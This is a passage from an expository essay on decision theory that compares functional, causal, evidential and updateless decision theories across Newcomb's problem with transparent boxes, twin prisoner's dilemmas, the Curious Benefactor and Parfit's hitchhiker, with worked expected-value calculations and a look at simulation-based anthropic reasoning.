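Even with a satisfactory logic of impossible suppositions, an agent would still need to learn which arrows leave OUTPUT. For physical causes, it could in principle run an experiment. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can say, even in principle, how to run one for a logical intervention, and they call this FDT's "epistemic problem".

Randomly assigning algorithms does not help. If a researcher replaces the program in one machine and leaves its twin alone, the twin behaves as before, and the experiment supports defection. If the researcher replaces the program in both machines at once, cooperators come out $999,000 ahead. But the researcher must first decide which machines count as running the agent's function, which is what the arrows from OUTPUT are supposed to show. Yudkowsky and Soares describe learning the structure of these dependencies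 from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by conditioning on the algorithm instead of setting any variable. An agent that learns that its own program cooperates also learns that its twin's does, whether or not the two have a common origin. This needs only ordinary probabilities, which the agent could estimate by watching similar agents. They think this approach is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. The substitute will be less satisfactory to anyone who thinks that Cheryl should eat her banana.

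Garrabrant (2021), in *Saving Time*, doubts that Pearl's graphs can represent logical nodes properly at all. "This agent takes one box" is a coarse description of a very complicated physical process. Once one knows every detail of the process, the coarse description follows. The usual rule would therefore draw the arrow from the detailed variable to the coarse one:

PHYSICAL PROCESS → OUTPUT

FDT needs the opposite arrow, from OUTPUT to the physical process. But if the graph is drawn that way, one could add a second copy of the coarse variable after the process, with exactly the same value, and Garrabrant asks what would stop anybody from swapping the two copies. Swapping them would leave the probabilities unchanged, since the copies never differ, but only setting the copy before the process changes the agent's behaviour.

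Garrabrant also describes pairs of programs that read each other's code, where each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Each program's cooperation seems to bring about the other's. Drawing an arrow in each direction creates a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. He hopes to avoid such loops by putting an abstract version of an event earlier than the event itself, but says nobody yet understands where this "logical" order comes from or how to learn it.

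### When two systems compute the same function

A predictor or a twin depends on OUTPUT only if it computes, or accurately represents, the agent's own function. William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that most ways of predicting people do neither. For example, a profiler who sorts people into northerners and southerners has no model of how they think, so FDT's graph has no arrow from OUTPUT to the profiler's forecast, and an FDT agent takes both boxes. FDT therefore recommends taking one box in far fewer versions of Newcomb's problem than its defenders' usual examples suggest.

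MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. If a predictor starts with crude statistics and gradually builds a better model of the agent, at some point it begins to count as computing the agent's function. FDT then switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, although the predictor has hardly changed. Defenders reply that CDT's recommendation can also reverse after a small adjustment to a coin that determines which of two causal structures applies.

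Looking at the options' expected values, and not just the choice, removes part of this objection. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor models the agent with probability s and otherwise uses the profile, which gets half of its forecasts right when somebody sets the agent's output. One-boxing is then worth 980,000s − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing. This difference rises smoothly with s, and the choice changes where the difference is zero, as it does under any theory that maximises an expected value. But the formula needs a value for s, and FDT has no rule for deciding how much a single process depends on OUTPUT if it is halfway between a statistical profile and a model of the agent.

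MacAskill's example of two calculators raises the same difficulty. One is ordinary, and the other is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Whether they run the same algorithm seems to depend not only on the machines but also on what people in the foreign country mean by the sign. A defender of FDT can answer that they do run the same algorithm, because anyone who knows the output of one can work out the output of the other. But that test is too broad, since someone who sees a northerner take one box can also infer what the profiler forecast. If being able to infer one thing from another were enough, FDT's graphs would include all the arrows they are supposed to leave out, and FDT would give the same answers as EDT.

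At the other extreme, FDT's formula includes P and G, the agent's exact probabilities and graph, in the node's name. A twin in a differently painted room has slightly different beliefs, so strictly speaking its output is a different node. Yudkowsky discussed such cases in 2010. A predictor could simulate Andy in a million rooms of different colours and find that he takes one box in 999 out of every 1,000, because the colour plays no part in his reasoning. It could also predict him by a shortcut, as the young Gauss is said to have summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. For imperfect predictions, Yudkowsky suggests drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast and giving it a probability. He calls his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that Bayesian networks are the wrong tool for uncertainty about mathematics.

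This is a practical problem because real twins are rarely exact. Two copies of a program that have had different experiences may still reason alike about the prisoner's dilemma. Given the payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile if one agent's output shifts the other's chance of cooperating by more than 0.1 percentage points. But neither FDT nor any experiment proposed so far provides a way to measure that shift.

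Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, rejects the theory for a different reason. He regards the twin's dilemma as one of the familiar situations in which irrational agents do better. To build an agent that does well in such situations, he would make it care about others rather than change its decision theory.

An agent that cooperates gives up $1,000 and makes its twin $1,000,000 richer, whatever the twin does. A CDT agent would therefore cooperate if it valued the twin's money at more than a thousandth of its own, with no need for a common origin or a logical node. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that valuing the twin's money changes the problem, because the payoff table was supposed to list everything the agent cares about. Schwarz agrees that it does, but thinks changing what the agent wants is the right way to build one that does well.

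## Observations made after the algorithm is fixed

In XOR Blackmail, the homeowner has already received the letter when deciding whether to pay. An FDT agent refuses only because it does not condition on having received the letter. Ignoring a letter one has just read looks odd. The benefit is easier to see in Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses. They ask what the agent should do when both boxes are full. It is certain that taking both brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. They acknowledge that most people would call taking both boxes the rational choice, but they recommend taking only the $1,000,000.

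### Forecasts that an agent can falsify

The story first has to specify what the predictor forecasts. Suppose it fills the second box if it expects the agent to take one box, whatever the agent sees. The agent sees the contents, so the forecast can influence the act. If the forecast also depends on the act, the arrows form a loop:

ACT → PREDICTION → ACT

A causal graph can't contain a loop, and this one reflects a real problem with the story. An agent can respond to a full box in two ways and to an empty box in two ways, so there are four possible algorithms:

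| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | One box |
| Take one | Take both | Either |
| Take both | Take one | Neither |
| Take both | Take both | Two boxes |

An agent with the third algorithm does the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, so no predictor could be right about it. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, it fills the second box and the agent takes both. If it expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty and the agent takes only that one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the arrows are not read as causes, because the statistical claim that forecasts match acts 99% of the time is also false of this agent.

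Christopher Meacham avoids the contradiction by stipulating that agents are not allowed to follow such algorithms. This does not solve the problem with the second algorithm, for which either forecast would come true. A perfect predictor could fill the box or leave it empty, and the story would not determine which.

Drescher, Yudkowsky and Soares, and MacDermott and colleagues all make the usual repair of changing what the predictor forecasts. It now forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box. Each of the four algorithms then has exactly one correct forecast. MacDermott and colleagues generalize this into a requirement that decision problems should be stated so that an accurate forecast depends on the agent's decision rule and not on its act. One can then choose any probabilities for the forecast given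 the decision rule, and any response to the forecast, without creating a loop.

The repair makes the predictor's record harder to check. Suppose 100 agents would all take both boxes on seeing a full one, and the predictor is right about 99 of them. It leaves 99 boxes empty and fills one. The 99 agents with empty boxes never show what they would have done with a full one, and the remaining agent takes both boxes. An observer would therefore see only one forecast tested, and that forecast would be wrong. To measure the predictor's accuracy, a researcher would have to record the forecasts and then fill every box regardless.

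### Giving every variable a mechanism

A kind of graph that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed for situations with several agents can represent the difference between an act and a rule for acting. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has a second node attached, called its mechanism. The mechanism fixes how the variable responds to its other parents, by giving it a probability for every combination of their values. Once the mechanisms have values, the usual factorisation holds:

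P(all variables | mechanisms) = product of P(variable | its parents, its mechanism)

The mechanism of an act is a decision rule, so it corresponds to the node ALGORITHM. With transparent boxes, its value is one of the four rows in the table. The forecast has no other parents, so its mechanism is just the probability that the predictor forecasts one box. Call this node ODDS. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's original problem as follows, leaving out the mechanism of the payoff:

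ALGORITHM → ODDS → PREDICTION → PAYOFF

ALGORITHM → ACT → PAYOFF

If the algorithm takes one box, ODDS is 99%, and otherwise it is 1%. The transparent problem has one more arrow, because the agent sees the result of the forecast:

PREDICTION → ACT

This creates no loop, since no arrow leads back to ALGORITHM. However, the notation doesn't justify the arrow from ALGORITHM to ODDS. A profiler's forecasts depend on the agent's background, so a graph for a profiler would need a node for that background, with arrows to both mechanisms.

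In the games that Hammond and colleagues study, arrows between mechanisms lead only into decision rules. For example, a firm may choose its hiring rule based on how common hard-working applicants are and on the rule that applicants follow. To fit their definition, Newcomb's predictor would have to be a second player whose rule responds to the agent's.

They also allow loops among mechanisms, because each player's best rule can depend on the other's. Such a loop may have several solutions or none. If each player makes one decision and responds as well as possible to the other, the solutions are the Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only their own rule. MacDermott and colleagues avoid these loops by treating the agent's rule as what the agent chooses.

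*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), a later paper on the same framework, calls a mechanised graph "independent" if it has no arrows between mechanisms. If Newcomb's problem were drawn that way, the predictor would have no skill.

### Two changes to the calculation

With a 99% accurate predictor, the four algorithms have these values before the agent has seen anything:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that the box is full | Expected winnings |
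|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 1% | $10,010 |

The first figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and the third is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. The best algorithm leaves the $1,000 behind only when the million is there.

Agents that follow CDT or EDT get the third figure. Both theories tell an agent to use everything it has observed:

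- EDT: E[PAYOFF | ACT = a, observation]
- CDT: E[PAYOFF | do(ACT = a), observation]

Once an EDT agent has seen the contents, its choice gives no further evidence about them, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" therefore applies to EDT agents too. If either kind of agent could commit in advance to taking only one box when it sees that the box is full, it would gain $979,010 on average.

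An agent could also try to get the higher figure without binding itself, by acting as it would have bound itself to act. MacDermott and colleagues show that this requires two changes to the CDT calculation. The agent has to set ALGORITHM instead of ACT, and it has to stop conditioning on what it sees. The next table covers all four combinations, assuming that half of all agents would take one box on seeing a full one. Each cell gives the value of taking one box, then the value of taking both. (When the agent sets ALGORITHM, it takes both boxes if the second is empty.)

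| | Condition on the full box | Ignore the full box |
|---|---|---|
| Set ACT | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| Set ALGORITHM | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | $990,010 / $11,000 |

One-boxing comes out ahead only in the last cell. When an agent sets ALGORITHM but conditions on the box being full, its algorithm influences the forecast in the graph. But the calculation treats the forecast as known, so this influence doesn't affect the answer.

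MacDermott and colleagues call the two changes together "updatelessness" because the agent does not update its probabilities on the observation. They prefer this name to "policy selection" and say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which selecting a rule and selecting an act give different answers for an agent that conditions on its observations.

For causal theories, though, Newcomb's original problem is an example, because setting ALGORITHM favours taking one box and setting ACT favours taking both, even though the agent observes nothing relevant. The first change, setting ALGORITHM instead of ACT, gives the agent influence over the forecast. The second preserves that influence after the agent has seen the result.

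The idea comes from Wei Dai, who described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an online post of 2009. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that knows its own source code and receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure formally. Before looking at the input, the algorithm considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates

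value of f = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the weight it gives to the world going as E describes if it implements f, and U(E) is how good that would be. It picks the mapping with the highest value. Only then does it read the input, and it returns whatever the chosen mapping prescribes.

An updateless agent therefore responds to what it sees. If the second box is empty, it takes both. But it doesn't use what it sees to decide which responses are best.

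Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result with a separate logical node for each observation. One node represents what the agent's function returns on seeing a full box, and the other what it returns on seeing an empty one. PREDICTION determines which of them controls ACT. An agent facing a full box sets the first node. When it imagines that node returning "take both", it imagines a world where the predictor foresaw this and the box is probably empty. (One formula in their paper still mentions the observation of a full box, but their figures do not condition on it. If they did, FDT would recommend both boxes.)

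### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two questions. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a physical graph or intervenes in a logical one. The second is whether it updates on its observations. This gives six theories, which they apply to both versions of Newcomb's problem and to the prisoner's dilemma against a twin:

| Theory | What the agent does | Opaque box | Full transparent box | Twin |
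|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on ACT and the observation | One | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets ACT, conditions on the observation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets ACT in a logical graph, conditions on the observation | One | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on ALGORITHM | One | One | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets ALGORITHM | One | One | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the logical node | One | One | Cooperate |

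All three updateless theories recommend taking only one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. They differ only in what they recommend in the twin case. Barnett's PCDT is a form of updateless CDT, though it cooperates with some twins.

MacDermott and colleagues described updateful FDT, which was then new. In this theory, the agent sets its act, and the arrow between algorithm and act is reversed to run from act to algorithm, so a different act implies a different algorithm and hence a different forecast. They note that this resembles Spohn's theory, in which an arrow also runs from the act to the forecast. Barnett finds it unclear what Spohn would recommend once the agent has observed something.

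The classification does not include an agent that sets its physical algorithm and still conditions on what it sees. Such an agent would take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, take both boxes if it could see the million, and defect against the twin. Anyone who accepts the case for setting ALGORITHM but is unwilling to ignore a million dollars they can see holds this seventh view.

### Is it rational to leave the $1,000?

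The case for taking both boxes is simpler here than in the original problem, because the agent doesn't need to consider what might be in the box or imagine a friend who has looked inside. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both always end up richer than those who take one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, while granting that most agents who do so leave with only $1,000.

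Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes rarely see a full one. They also argue from the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something, since it can always ignore what it learns. Yet an EDT agent, unlike an FDT agent, would pay to wear a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes. If the predictor knew about the blindfold, the agent would be back in the original problem and would expect $990,000 instead of $11,000.

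A two-boxer can answer that the agent loses because the predictor foresees what the agent would do with the information and leaves the box empty, not because seeing the contents is itself harmful. The economists' principle assumes that nobody else acts on the fact that the agent will be informed, which also fails in ordinary bargaining. The blindfold argument does show that an EDT agent would pay to avoid applying its own theory to everything it could know. A CDT agent would not buy the blindfold, because it would take both boxes with or without one.

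### The Curious Benefactor

In the transparent problem, the agent's algorithm influences what the agent sees. Ignoring an observation is harder to defend when the algorithm has no influence on it, as in a case that Barnett calls the Curious Benefactor. A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid the $5 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the psychologist explains all this and asks for the $5.

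The case is a variant of *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted online in 2009 with stakes of $100 and $10,000. Its graph, with ACT standing for whether the agent pays when asked, has these arrows:

ALGORITHM → PREDICTION → PAYOFF

ALGORITHM → ACT → PAYOFF

COIN → ACT

COIN → PAYOFF

If the agent treats the coin as still undecided, and the psychologist never errs, the two algorithms are worth:

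- pay when asked: 0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50
- refuse when asked: $0

If the agent conditions on tails, paying is worth −$5 and refusing is worth $0, so both CDT and EDT agents refuse. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an online reference article, calls them dynamically inconsistent because they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

The first calculation favours paying even if the psychologist predicts only slightly better than chance. If he forecasts either kind of algorithm correctly with probability q, the paying algorithm has the higher expected payoff whenever 1,000,000 × (2q − 1) exceeds 5, that is, whenever q is above 50.00025%.

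PCDT's formula doesn't determine whether the agent pays, because it sets ALGORITHM without specifying whether COIN should be tails or random. Barnett adds a rule that the agent should not condition on anything that happened after its algorithm existed and before it acts. The agent then treats the coin as random and pays the $5.

Under this rule, the answer depends on whether the algorithm existed before the coin toss, and Barnett dates the algorithm from its earliest physical form. If the psychologist tossed the coin the day after somebody wrote the agent's program, the agent ignores the result and pays. If he tossed it the day before, the rule doesn't apply, so the agent can condition on tails and refuse. Dai's agent would pay in both cases, because it evaluates its mappings before reading any input, including the result of the toss.

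Barnett considers the objection that a swindler could cheat an agent like this by tossing the coin until it landed tails, then telling the same story and collecting $5 every time. Barnett replies that this would be a different problem, in which PCDT recommends refusing.

The reply is correct for an agent that knows it is dealing with a swindler. But suppose that a proportion c of the people who tell this story are honest, and that the agent can't distinguish them from the rest. The paying algorithm is then worth

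c × $499,997.50 − (1 − c) × $5

which is positive whenever c is above about 1 in 100,000. An updateless agent would go on paying even if it thought that 9,999 out of 10,000 of these people were swindlers. That is the right policy if the proportion is accurate. It also means that the agent's losses depend heavily on tiny probabilities that it has little means of estimating.

### Only the actual world matters

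Barnett considers a different objection the most serious. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so the million belongs to a course of events that did not happen, and nothing the agent does now can bring it about. Barnett expresses the objection by quoting Tolkien's Gandalf, who says that we have only to decide what to do with "the time that is given us", and notes that the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood has built a decision theory on this principle.

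Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in the Curious Benefactor, and defends ignoring observations by appealing to another case, Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is stranded in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it promises to pay her once they arrive. She can't enforce the promise, but she is very good at detecting lies.

A CDT or EDT agent that has reached the city sees nothing to gain by paying. In the desert, it can foresee that it won't pay, so it can't sincerely promise to, and the driver leaves it to die. A PCDT agent ranks algorithms by how well they would do from the start, without conditioning on having reached the city. It finds that paying is better, so it sincerely promises to pay and keeps the promise.

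Yudkowsky and Soares put the fare at $1,000, the cost of being left to die at $1,000,000 and the driver's accuracy at 99%. The two algorithms are then worth:

- pay in the city: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- refuse in the city: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The difference is $979,010, the same as the value of the commitment with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are the same. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid image of dying in the desert, or the feeling that it is wrong to cheat somebody who saved your life, may influence them. They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how a problem is described deserve little trust.

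If people would pay the driver out of gratitude or honesty, their agreement that one should pay is no evidence for updatelessness. A CDT agent that cared enough about keeping promises would pay too, and the driver would believe it. The case tests updatelessness only if the agent wants nothing but to survive and keep its money, and it is less obvious that such an agent should pay once it is safe.

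In the hitchhiker problem, an agent that pays the driver is alive in the actual world, probably because it is the kind of agent that pays. In the Curious Benefactor, an agent that pays the psychologist after tails has gained nothing in the actual world from being that kind of agent. Somebody could therefore condition only on observations that the algorithm does not influence. This would include the coin but exclude arriving in the city, which is an effect of the algorithm, so on this view the agent pays the driver and refuses the psychologist.

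A variant from an online discussion is a problem for this compromise. The psychologist asks for $5 however the coin lands. He then pays $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $999,995 either way. An agent that conditions on the coin sees that its $5 could bring a reward only if the coin had landed the other way, so it always refuses and gets nothing. The algorithm has no influence on the coin here either, but the agent that always pays is richer in the actual world, whether the coin lands heads or tails.

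A defender of CDT will point out that handing over the $5 after heads still gains the agent nothing. The million comes from what the agent would have done after tails, just as the million in Newcomb's problem comes from what the predictor foresaw. The variant therefore won't persuade somebody who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It is a stronger argument against somebody who sets ALGORITHM there but wants to keep conditioning on coins.

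### An agent that may be inside the forecast

An agent that sees a full box can conclude that the real box is full only if it knows that it is not a simulation. Neal's argument about conscious simulations applies here too. A predictor that simulates how the agent would respond to a full box has to show the simulation a full box. An agent that sees a million dollars may therefore be the simulation, and if it is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. If the agent cares about the real agent's winnings, CDT can favour taking one box, just as it can when the box is opaque.

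The same reasoning applies to the Curious Benefactor. Suppose the psychologist runs a simulation only after heads, and shows it a coin that has landed tails. An agent that sees tails is equally likely to be the simulation after heads or the real agent after tails. Under CDT, paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50. An updateless agent calculates the same value, but the CDT agent does so after conditioning on everything it saw.

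*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this method extends by asking whether CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about which copy one might be, can always recommend the policy that looks best before the problem begins. The first test case has an opaque box and a predictor with 75% accuracy. One can model the predictor as tossing a coin, then either deciding at random whether to fill the box or simulating the agent and acting on the result. Before the problem begins, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

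The agent's probability of being the simulation is disputed in this model because the simulation exists only after one result of the coin toss. If facing the boxes gives the agent no evidence about the coin, the probability is one quarter. If the agent gives more weight to a result that produces more copies of it, the probability is one third. CDT favours taking one box in both cases, by $249,250 and about $332,667 respectively. Cooper and colleagues build on the second approach because earlier work had shown that it makes the best advance policy acceptable to CDT when all the dependence comes from exact copies.

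They then consider cases where something depends on the agent's policy in a more complicated way. In one example, a forgetful twin faces the prisoner's dilemma twice. Each time, the twin cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

where p is the agent's own probability of cooperating. Nobody in the story simulates anybody. But the twin behaves exactly as if it ran three simulations of the agent, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. The twin chooses twice, so the model contains six simulations and one real agent. The agent then gives itself a 1/7 chance of being the real one.

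Cooper and colleagues prove that a method of this kind works whenever the dependence is differentiable. CDT then allows the best advance policy, though it may also allow worse ones. The proof does not address whether the beliefs are reasonable. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, even a forecast in somebody's mind. Neal's argument extends only to conscious forecasts.

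The method is not guaranteed to work when a small change in the agent's policy makes the forecast jump. For example, a predictor that always forecasts the more likely act switches its forecast when an act's probability crosses 50%. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with such jumps, CDT will not accept the policy that is best in advance, whatever reasonable beliefs the agent has about which copy it is.
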